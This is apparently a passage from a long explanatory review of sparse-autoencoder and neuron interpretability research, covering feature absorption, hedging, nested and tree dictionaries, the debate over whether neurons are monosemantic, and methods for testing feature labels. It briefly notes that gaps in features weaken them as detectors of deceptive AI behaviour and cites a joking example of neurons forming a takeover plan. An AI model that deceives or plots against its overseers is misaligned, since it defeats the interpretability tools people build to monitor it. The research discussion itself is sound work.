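The researchers then checked whether the model used this part of the feature. They switched off each feature at "short" and measured the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. According to Shi and colleagues, switching off feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while switching off any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from feature 1085, switching off the rest of the feature had no significant effect. So in the SAE's reconstruction, the information that "short" starts with S came from the feature for the word itself.

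### How common the gaps are

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues had to exclude ordinary splitting, in which several features together cover a letter. One SAE, for example, had separate features for capital L and small l. They therefore looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's features fired. They counted a token as absorption if the feature with the largest effect on the answer pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest effect. The absorption rate is the number of tokens counted as absorption divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

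"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and the paper's own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In the Gemma SAEs, the absorption rate rose with dictionary width and fell when more features could be active at once, but showed no clear pattern across layers. The highest average rates were about 0.35, so the letter features in those SAEs missed about a third of the words that the probe got right.

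The true rate could be higher, because the measure doesn't count weak firing or cases where several features share the absorbed direction. But Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and didn't estimate how often the measure gives false positives. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

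Absorption may also be unusually likely for spelling features, since "short" always starts with S but "Starbucks" isn't always about coffee. None of these studies measured absorption for a topic like coffee.

A later benchmark, SAEBench, compared more than 200 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Shi and colleagues report that widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and the scores of automated explanations for every type of SAE. But absorption got worse for every type except the Matryoshka SAE. In a wider dictionary, a feature's label may therefore predict its activations better even though the feature misses more examples of the concept.

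A feature can also stay silent for reasons other than absorption. In their geometric account of SAEs, Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and say that a feature detects it only if the feature fires on practically all of them. This definition identifies a gap but not its cause, which in a TopK SAE could just be competition from stronger features.

The general coffee feature in Llama didn't fire on "ristretto", but absorption is a doubtful explanation. Absorption requires a more specific feature, and "ristretto" is probably too rare to have one. The model's vector for the word may instead contain little of the coffee direction, which a probe trained to recognise coffee could test.

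### The opposite fault in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows why narrowing a dictionary doesn't cure absorption, even if widening it makes absorption worse. In a narrow dictionary, the reconstruction error causes feature hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts already seen in Dorrell's example of dogs and labradors.

Suppose the dictionary has room for a coffee feature but not for a Starbucks feature. Four in five coffee tokens have the vector c, and the rest are "Starbucks", which has the vector c + s. A feature that points exactly along c has an average squared error of 0.20, all of it from Starbucks. The error is lowest, at 0.15, when the feature is turned about 13 degrees towards s, so that it contains about a quarter as much of s as of c. Chanin and colleagues found the same proportion when they trained a one-feature SAE on artificial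 data with these frequencies.

The two faults have opposite effects on the coffee feature:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | coffee only | coffee and Starbucks |
| Part of the loss responsible | reconstruction error | sparsity penalty |
| Coffee feature's encoder row | includes some of s | subtracts s |
| Coffee feature's decoder direction | includes some of s | c |
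| Activation on plain "coffee" | 0.97 | 1 |
| Activation on "Starbucks" | 1.20 | 0 |

Mentions of Starbucks would top the list of the coffee feature's strongest examples in the narrow dictionary but wouldn't appear on it in the wide one, even though the model's vectors are the same in both cases.

A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging here because Starbucks occurs only with coffee, so including some of s doesn't make the feature fire on more tokens. A strong penalty kept two concepts separate when they merely tended to occur together. But if they tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the other concept, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

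To measure hedging in real models, researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should move as training removed that concept from it. They measured this movement along the new features' directions and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect the result, because it doesn't change the general feature's decoder direction.

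In one trial, researchers added a single feature, which came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets. This general feature appears to have stopped representing part of a more specific concept.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but it didn't reach zero even at the largest width. The choice of width is therefore a trade-off between a coffee feature that mixes in neighbouring concepts and one that misses some of its own examples. Allowing more active features per token may help with both faults up to a point. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs with too few active features mixed correlated concepts, but SAEs with too many learned poor mixtures of another kind.

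Shi and colleagues also question whether such mixing is always an error. The model itself may store correlated concepts in overlapping directions, as in Prieto and colleagues' experiment with "Beatles" and the band members' surnames. If so, a coffee feature that includes part of the Starbucks concept might accurately reflect the model's own representation.

### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE puts its features in a fixed order. It reconstructs the activation vector from the first group of features alone, from the first two groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions.

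This makes a gap in a general feature expensive. Suppose the coffee feature is in the first group and the Starbucks feature is in the second, and that the sparsity penalty applies to each attempt. For the word "Starbucks", the loss is:

| Coffee feature | First group alone | Both groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | error 1, penalty λ | error 0, penalty 2λ | 1 + 3λ |
| silent | error 2, no penalty | error 0, penalty λ | 2 + λ |

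In an ordinary SAE, only the column for both groups counts toward the loss, so the loss is always lower when the broad feature doesn't fire. In the Matryoshka SAE, this is true only if λ is above 0.5.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the kind of gap that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, ordinary SAEs developed similar gaps, while Matryoshka SAEs kept the general features active.

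On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at removing one chosen concept while leaving others intact. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse, and they took somewhat longer to train. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 features led on five of eight measures. According to Shi and colleagues, later auditors advised against using two of the eight, though they didn't examine the absorption measure.

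The method also brings back hedging, because the first group acts as a very narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder row and absorption removes some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In an artificial example with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect features.

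The researchers trained ten SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for each setting, using five groups that ranged from 128 features to the full dictionary of 32,768. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on most measures and kept absorption low. But the right balance depends on how often each specific concept occurs, so a weight that suits Starbucks might not suit espresso. The researchers showed that a single weight can't always cancel both faults for every feature.

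*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions and a Matryoshka SAE only 0.03%. These directions had no hierarchy for nesting to capture. But BatchTopK SAEs without nesting also recovered almost none of them, so nesting may not have caused the failure.

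In a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher decides in advance that there will be general and specific groups of features, and training fills those groups. A neat hierarchy in the SAE therefore doesn't show that the model has one.

### A tree of features

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific feature belongs to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into the dictionary. Each feature below the top layer has at most one parent and can fire only when that parent is active. If the Starbucks feature is a child of the coffee feature, it can't fire unless the coffee feature does.

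Two features can fire together without one being a subtype of the other. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. If firing were the only test, politics would count as a subtype of time. They therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to help rebuild the child's concept. The loss encourages this by measuring the reconstruction error after each layer of the tree, much as a Matryoshka SAE does after each group.

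The links between parent and child features can change during training. If a child feature stops firing altogether, the training procedure reassigns it to another parent, preferably one whose activations still leave a large reconstruction error.

Cao and colleagues compared several types of SAE on one layer of GPT-2 small, mostly with 24,576 features. On the first-letter task, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had about the same amount of absorption, and both had less than TopK SAEs. At about 6,000 features, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately than either other type and had many more parent–child pairs that met both conditions. Sibling features fired together less than 3% of the time, so the children mostly covered different cases.

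Another type, the Matching Pursuit SAE, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than the TopK SAEs, which also suggests that good reconstruction doesn't rule out gaps.

The main drawback of a Tree SAE is that some features are dead, meaning they never fire, because a child with an unsuitable parent gets few chances to fire. In one test, reassigning children to different parents reduced the share of dead features from 8% to almost zero in the worst-affected layer. That test also used an extra loss in every layer to revive dead features. The researchers used that loss only in the first layer of their main SAEs, which improved reconstruction but left more features dead. Some links in the finished trees still joined unrelated concepts.

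A tree in which each feature has only one parent may also not suit Starbucks, which is both a coffee brand and a company. If the Starbucks feature's parent is a company feature, the coffee feature can still fail to fire on "Starbucks". Even if the coffee feature were a parent, partial absorption would still be possible, since a child can fire when its parent is only weakly active.

### What a clean label can hide

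A list of a feature's strongest examples can't show where the feature fails to fire, because it includes only text on which the feature fires. If a coffee feature never fires on "Starbucks", its top twenty examples can still all be about coffee, and a longer list won't reveal the gap. The label "coffee" would fit every example but would be a poor guide to when the feature doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues warn that such gaps make features unreliable as detectors, especially where a missed case could be serious, as with deceptive behaviour.

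Steering can also fail to reveal the gap. An absorbed coffee feature still has a clean decoder direction, so turning it up should produce text about coffee, as its label predicts. On a passage about Starbucks, though, the coffee feature may already be at zero while the Starbucks feature supplies the coffee direction, so turning the coffee feature down would not change the output. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using the concept of coffee.

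To find the examples a coffee feature misses, researchers have to start with text they already know is about coffee and check where the feature doesn't fire. They then need a probe to check that the activation vector contains information about coffee in those places, and an intervention to find which feature contributes it. Until someone has done this, the label "mentions of coffee" is best understood as "some mentions of coffee".

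## Is a broad feature one concept or several?

Suppose that a coffee feature has no gaps and fires every time on coffee, espresso, cafés and Starbucks. Whether it stands for one concept or several depends on how we count concepts. Four criteria give different answers for three pairs of triggers:

| Criterion | Coffee and cafés | Coffee and tea | Coffee and coffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short description covers them | one | one | one |
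| Separate labels make the total description longer | one, narrowly | two, unless other hot drinks are triggers too | one |
| The model treats them alike | two | nearly one | one at the token "coff", two after it |
| The triggers match a set that people have named | one if "coffee culture" is on the list | one if the feature covers all hot drinks | one if spellings are on the list |

### Short descriptions and what they cost

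Automated explanation searches for a short phrase that covers a feature's triggers. This is too easy a test of whether the feature is one concept, since "coffee and the places that serve it" covers coffee and cafés, "hot drinks" covers coffee and tea, and "words that start with 'coff'" covers coffee and coffin. The test is harder if the phrase must also exclude inputs that don't activate the feature. "Hot drinks" is then a bad description of a feature that doesn't fire on cocoa. But a long enough description can still cover any set of triggers by listing them with "or" between them.

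Minimum description length, a principle from statistics and information theory, puts a price on those extra words. We add the length of the labels to the length of a list of exceptions and choose whichever labels give the smallest total. Suppose, with invented prices, that a simple label costs 20 bits, a longer one costs 30, and each exception costs 10:

| What the feature fires on | Single label | Exceptions | Total | Two simple labels |
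|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee and cafés | coffee and the places that serve it (30) | none | 30 | 40 |
| coffee and tea only | hot drinks (20) | cocoa, maté, mulled wine | 50 | 40 |
| coffee and coffin, but not coffer | starts with "coff" (20) | coffer | 30 | 40 |

By this count, coffee belongs with coffin but not with tea. But whether two triggers belong together depends on what else the feature fires on. If it also fired on cocoa, maté and mulled wine, the label "hot drinks" would take 20 bits and five separate labels would take 100, so coffee and tea would belong together.

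The result also depends on the language of the labels. In French, "café" means both the drink and the shop, so a single label for the two is shorter than in English. Changing the language provably changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, but for labels this short, that amount could exceed the length of the label.

We can also count the bits needed to record which features are active. Picking out one feature from 32,768 takes 15 bits. If coffee and cafés are both active on a token, one shared feature saves 15 bits compared with two separate ones. If only one of them is active, the shared feature saves nothing and doesn't record which one it was. Merging therefore makes more sense for concepts that are often active together than for concepts that rarely are, such as coffee and coffin.

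### What the model treats alike

Perhaps our labels matter less than how the model processes the inputs that activate the feature. An SAE feature adds the same decoder direction whatever activates it, so we can't use that direction to determine whether the model treats two inputs alike. We have to look at what activates the feature and how later layers use its output.

"Coffee" and "tea" are the most interchangeable, since one can replace the other in many sentences. "Café" can't replace "coffee" in "she drank her coffee", so a model that predicts text well has to distinguish the two words somewhere in its computation.

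The feature that fires on the token "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins" is a special case because it has a single trigger. The two words differ only after that token, so if the earlier text is the same, the model's vectors at "coff" are identical. The feature seems odd only because we think of coffee and coffins as separate subjects.

### Matching sets of examples

Zhang and colleagues treat both concepts and features as sets of examples. A feature detects a concept if it fires on practically all of the concept's examples. They also define two stricter standards. A feature separates a concept if it also doesn't fire on anything else in the data, and it approximates the concept if the match extends to inputs beyond the data.

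A feature that fires on coffee and cafés detects both concepts but doesn't separate either one. If we add "coffee culture" to our list of concepts, the same feature may separate that one, even though the model hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues accept this consequence and describe polysemanticity as relative to the human vocabulary.

A ReLU feature always fires in one connected region, even if people see no link between its triggers, so having a single region doesn't make it a single concept. The region is connected because, before ReLU, the score of a vector halfway between two others is the average of their scores. If coffee scores 1.5 and café scores 0.5, a vector halfway between them scores 1, so the feature fires there too. In a TopK SAE, the region can be in several pieces, because only the highest-scoring features fire and others may outscore this one in between.

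Zhang and colleagues tested how well features match human categories, using the first-letter task and 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the least frequent feature that fired on at least 70% of the words starting with it. The tokens that triggered this feature roughly matched the words starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the general pattern was something like "the letter near the start". That description was also inexact, since a rule written for the B feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. Because these features rarely matched even a category as simple as a first letter, we shouldn't expect a feature to match "coffee" neatly.

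### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

The question of what counts as one meaning became a public dispute on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most units in modern networks have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It concerns neurons, the model's own units, rather than SAE features, so it can't settle whether a coffee feature is one concept. But Cammarata has to decide what counts as one meaning, as we do here.

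Cammarata helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, but he now thinks it was mostly wrong. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one trigger during training and then adds others related to those it already has. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

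A coffee neuron could broaden in the same way, from coffee to cafés to people working on laptops. Each step makes sense, but coffee and laptops have little in common, so no short description covers the whole chain unless it lists the steps. It is also hard to predict new triggers from a chain. We could guess that they will be close to existing ones, but "diy" might as easily have led to hardware shops or home repairs. By our standard for broad features, such a chain falls somewhere between a broad unit and a grab-bag.

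Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. He added newer architectural improvements, kept the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

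This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, and it fits the four-drinks example, where having too few features favoured merging only related things. But the evidence comes from an image model, and a language model has far more to represent.

### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons, because a neuron that responds to coffee when positive and to tax law when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

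The 90% also depends on how we treat weak activations. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and steam engines. If we count the weak activations, each neuron may have several jobs rather than one. Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the samples he examined more closely aren't arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim, because it allows a neuron to have two jobs if they are related. He warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

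He also audited GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but disagreement over what counts as one meaning could change the result much more.

A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of the same model's neurons interpretable. Those were the neurons whose automatically generated labels accounted for about half the variance in activation, a correlation of about 0.7. The project measured how well a label predicts the strength of a neuron's activations, whereas the new audits test whether the neuron's triggers have something in common.

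The two measures can disagree. For example, a neuron might fire at 9 on one coffee word, at 1 on three others, and not at all on six unrelated words. An auditor would say it represents one concept, because it responds only to coffee. But the label "coffee" predicts the same activation for all four coffee words, so its correlation with the neuron's actual activations is only about 0.56. The label therefore accounts for 31% of the variance, and the neuron fails the 2023 test. A neuron that fires equally on coffee and tax law would pass with the label "coffee or tax law", though it represents two concepts.

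So we can't say that the share of understandable neurons has risen from 1.7% to 70%, and especially not to 90%, because that figure comes from a different model. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi makes the same point about the 90% figure, though he considers the work an important advance. Better tools probably account for some of the increase in the reported figures, but we don't know how much.

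### Is a unifying story too easy to find?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, and that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

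A related worry is that people can come up with a unifying story afterwards for almost any set of triggers. Cammarata's best-known example, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, raises this worry. Researchers had long treated the neuron as a standard case of arbitrary mixing. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recalls looking at the images again, asking what one thing the neuron might detect, and deciding within seconds that it was a V shape.

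Cammarata also says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, meaning that nobody has found a good explanation for it yet. He doesn't apply this to every case, and lists superposition and poor learning among the possible reasons for a confusing neuron. If researchers did apply it to every case, no neuron could count against his theory, because they could always say that its explanation hadn't been found yet.

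The best reply to the worry is the standard we set for broad features: a good story has to predict new triggers, and non-triggers too. "V shape" makes different predictions from other descriptions of the same neuron. The two news reports give its responses to further images:

| Image | "Cat faces and car fronts" | "Animal faces and car fronts" | "V shapes" | The neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | no | yes | yes | fires |
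| V-shaped flames | no | no | yes | fires |
| Pool table | no | no | perhaps, at the corners | fires |
| Dobermann's face | no | yes | unclear | doesn't fire |
| Snail's shell | no | no | no | doesn't fire |

The flames are the best evidence for "V shapes", because neither of the other descriptions predicts them. IBTimes UK reports that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on the neuron, which also fits. The dobermann counts against "animal faces" but doesn't clearly support "V shapes", because many dobermanns have ears cropped to points. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as detecting pointy objects, which arguably gets the dobermann wrong. The pool table fits "V shapes" only if a corner counts as a V.

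"V shape" is therefore better than the old description, but it's loose enough to fit some results after the fact. The images test the description only if it came first and was precise enough to be wrong. Plain drawings of a V at different angles and widths would be a fairer test than photographs, which contain many other shapes.

Another of Cammarata's examples comes closer to a real test. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in base64. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also gave "pr". The "pr" description came before the decoding, so the decoding could have proved it wrong.

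To judge this evidence, though, we would need to decode addresses on which the neuron didn't fire, because "product", "profile" and "private" all begin with "pr" and are common in web addresses. If one address in five contained such a word, three random addresses would all contain one about once in 125 tries. If half of them did, it would happen once in eight.

So the examples differ in strength. The "pr" explanation passed a test it could have failed, and the V-shape explanation predicts more than the one it replaced. The "do it yourself" example shows how a neuron may have developed, but nobody would have predicted that example knowing only that the neuron fires on "iy".

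### A companion paper about what neurons do

Some of Goodfire's evidence comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of these groups for each token. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

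Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then group the cases into what they call modes. They start with these connections rather than with whether the neuron's triggers look alike. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

This lets researchers measure whether the model treats triggers alike. If the same earlier neurons made a coffee neuron fire on "coffee" and on "café", and the same later neurons used its output, the two words would belong to one mode. The method partly answers Nanda's objection, because the groups come from the model's own connections rather than from an explanation that seems to fit. Researchers still have to decide how similar two cases must be to share a mode, so the number of modes also depends on their choice.

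One neuron in the paper's appendix responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for "tornado". The link could be weather, since tornadoes occur in Colorado, or spelling, since both words end in "ado", much as coffee and coffin both start with "coff". The neuron might also fire on "Kansas" if the link is weather, or on "avocado" if it is spelling.

AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in three ways:

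- A judge model used a description to tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description. After they had switched the neuron off, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage, measured against the most that any simulation could repair.
- They used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

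These results are good evidence that the descriptions are informative. They don't show that each neuron has one meaning, because an accurate description can list two. A judge who knew that a neuron responds to "coffee or tax law" could easily tell the text that activates it from random text. Random text is also an easy comparison, since few random passages are related to either subject.

### Two Johns and one neuron

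*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond a feature's triggers. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", even though its triggers mix computer security with the New Testament. An automated description based on the neuron's activations didn't mention the name.

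The neuron can be described as representing one concept, "the name John", which covers both cases, and its contribution is the same in each. The program and the evangelist are different subjects, though. As with "coff", the neuron seems to have a single job that applies across topics people consider separate.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for Cammarata's view, but it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic in the usual sense, because a neuron can respond to unrelated things in different texts without contributing two concepts in either text.

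### Do the neurons explain the model?

Even if most neurons have clear meanings, a model may use too many at once for people to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that the model they studied predicted nearly as well without most of them. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, extended this test to 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Goodfire tested, the share was about 12% once all its active neurons were included.

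The same reply suggests that experts can make neurons look more coherent than they are. A router sends each token to certain experts. If it sent mostly food words to one expert, a neuron there might appear to respond only to coffee because it received few words about other subjects. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So the sorting accounted for much of their apparent coherence. But inneratom-ai didn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

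None of this directly tests Cammarata's 90% claim. An independent labelling study of the claim was still only planned when inneratom-ai replied on 28 November 2026.

### Does one feature have a meaning of its own?

All of these counts assume that a unit has a meaning by itself. But according to holism about meaning, a view in the philosophy of language, a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words, perhaps to the whole language. "Coffee" means what it does partly because English also has "tea", "decaf" and "café". If the same is true inside a language model, we can't say how many concepts a coffee feature stands for without looking at the other features.

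The way models learn gives this view some support. In the theory of shared contexts, the vector for "coffee" depends on how its contexts compare with those of every other word. Removing every mention of tea from the training text would therefore change the vector for "coffee".

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a feature's usefulness can depend on the features it combines with. In artificial data, they placed one concept in the middle of several others, where no single flat boundary could separate it. The best single feature detected it with an F1 score of 0.405. Requiring seven features to fire together raised the score to 0.887. None of the seven was a good detector by itself, but each ruled out some of the wrong examples. A feature whose triggers seem unrelated might likewise help to identify a concept when combined with other features.

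Two features together can also have a meaning that neither has alone. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting. The tokens that activated both included "add", "insert" and "delete", all ways of editing a list. However, the researchers could find no meaning for other pairs, even when the two features fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance. Simple rules described only 31% of the overlaps well.

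If meanings depend on combinations, labels for single units are incomplete, because even correct labels don't show what the units mean together. Hindustan Times attributes a worry of this kind to Nanda. In its deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Cammarata also stresses connections, but is more hopeful. He argues that explaining one unit limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more units are explained. His claim is about the evidence for a unit's meaning, so it could be true even if each unit has a meaning of its own.

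The evidence in the companion paper fits a weak form of holism better than a strong one. If a neuron's meaning depended on everything else in the model, a short description of that neuron alone shouldn't predict its strong activations as well as it does. On the weaker view, a coffee feature may have a fairly stable core, such as the drink, while neighbouring features determine what else it covers. Without a café feature, it might have to cover cafés, and with a Starbucks feature, it might not fire on "Starbucks" at all. The number of concepts in the coffee feature would then depend partly on the other features in the dictionary.

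## How can a feature's activations show whether it is coherent?

We can check a proposed label for a coffee feature against the text on which the feature fires, however many concepts we count in it. Most people start with the examples on which it fires most strongly, but these seem to fit the label better than the weaker ones do. Templeton and colleagues measured this difference for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including those for the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure.

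For each feature, they sampled about 1,000 activations of all strengths from the SAE's training text. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, then rated how well each text matched the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clearly about the concept). Ronge and colleagues borrowed this scale for their coffee sentences. The texts with strong activations all matched well, but the ratings fell as the activations weakened. For example, some weak activations of the transit feature came from mechanical instructions about which hole to use for which part.

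This could have several causes. A weak activation may mean that the model is less sure the concept is present, or that the text is about a related idea. Interference or flaws in the SAE may add stray activations. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that the strongest examples don't reveal. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which of these is responsible.

Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about weak activations, because strong ones have the most effect on the model's output. But a broad feature's label has to cover the weak activations too, since cafés and coffee machines may appear mostly among them. The researchers also chose the four features for their unusually straightforward labels, so other features may match their labels less well.

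### Counting a coffee feature's triggers

Suppose a feature fires on 500 tokens in a text of one million. Of these, 200 are about the drink, 180 are about cafés and coffee equipment, and 120 are unrelated to coffee. We can sort them by strength into five groups of 100:

| Strength | Drink | Cafés and equipment | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Third | 30 | 50 | 20 |
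| Fourth | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Weakest | 5 | 35 | 60 |

Only 200 of the 500 activations are about the drink, so the label "coffee" has a specificity of 40%, though anyone who read only the top twenty examples would probably choose it. The label "coffee and its settings" fits 380 of the 500, which raises specificity to 76%.

To calculate sensitivity, we also need to know how many relevant tokens the feature misses. Suppose the text contains 600 tokens from the whole coffee cluster, 220 of them about the drink. We can also try a much wider label, "food and drink". Suppose 60 of the 120 unrelated tokens are about other food, and the text contains 20,000 tokens about food and drink in total.

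| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 40% | 91% | 0.56 |
| coffee and its settings | 76% | 63% | 0.69 |
| food and drink | 88% | 2% | 0.04 |

The feature is the same in every row. When it fires, the text matches the drink label less than half the time and the coffee scene label about three times in four. Widening a label can only raise its specificity or leave it unchanged, so a high specificity means little without the sensitivity for the same label.

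We should also compare specificity with how common the concept is. The coffee cluster makes up 0.06% of this text, so a specificity of 76% is more than 1,200 times what we would expect from a feature that fired at random. A quarter of the feature's activations don't fit the cluster, but that alone doesn't make it a grab-bag. We also need to know whether these 120 exceptions have anything in common, which specificity doesn't measure. If they were all about coffins, the feature would have a second theme, but if they were scattered over many subjects, they would probably be noise.

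Weighting activations by strength also reduces the influence of the weak ones. If the average activations in the five groups are 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1, 90% of the feature's total activation comes from the coffee cluster. We could also ignore the two weakest groups, which would raise specificity to 92% but lower sensitivity to 46%. Templeton and colleagues found that setting very weak activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

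A random sample of 100 of the 500 activations would be enough to estimate specificity with a standard error of about four percentage points. Estimating sensitivity takes far more work, because the 220 coffee tokens that the feature missed could be anywhere in the million tokens.

### Testing a label against other text

Language models can do much of this checking. Researchers often use one of two tests:

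- In detection, they give a language model the feature's label and a mixture of passages. The language model has to pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, they also mark some tokens in each passage. The language model has to decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

A label can score high on detection but low on fuzzing. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for checking automated explanations, points out that this result suggests the label fits the context but misses a pattern in the tokens. The Llama feature that fires after "cup of", whatever the next word is, might produce this result if it were labelled "drinks", because that label would pick out many of the right passages but often the wrong tokens.

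Both tests depend on what researchers choose for comparison, and they often choose random text. Suppose a judge applies each of our three labels perfectly to 100 tokens that activate the coffee feature and 100 that don't. The judge's accuracy depends on where the second hundred come from:

| Label | Random text | Text about other food and drink |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 70% | 70% |
| coffee and its settings | 88% | 88% |
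| food and drink | 93% | 44% |

The broadest label gets the best detection score when the test uses random text for comparison, because random text is seldom about food. Comparing with text about tea, bread and wine instead shows that this label is far too broad. A high detection score therefore doesn't rule out an overly broad label unless the test includes near misses such as these.

### Tea shops, coffins and blenders

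Near misses work best when we choose them to separate particular labels. Five words are enough to distinguish five descriptions of a coffee feature:

| Label | tea shop | coffin | blender | barista | Kaffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee as a drink | no | no | no | no | yes |
| coffee and its settings | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| hot drinks | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| words starting with "coff" | no | yes | no | no | no |
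| kitchen equipment | no | no | yes | no | no |

We should write down these predictions before running the model. We should also test each word in several sentences that don't mention coffee before it, so that attention can't carry the topic over from earlier words.

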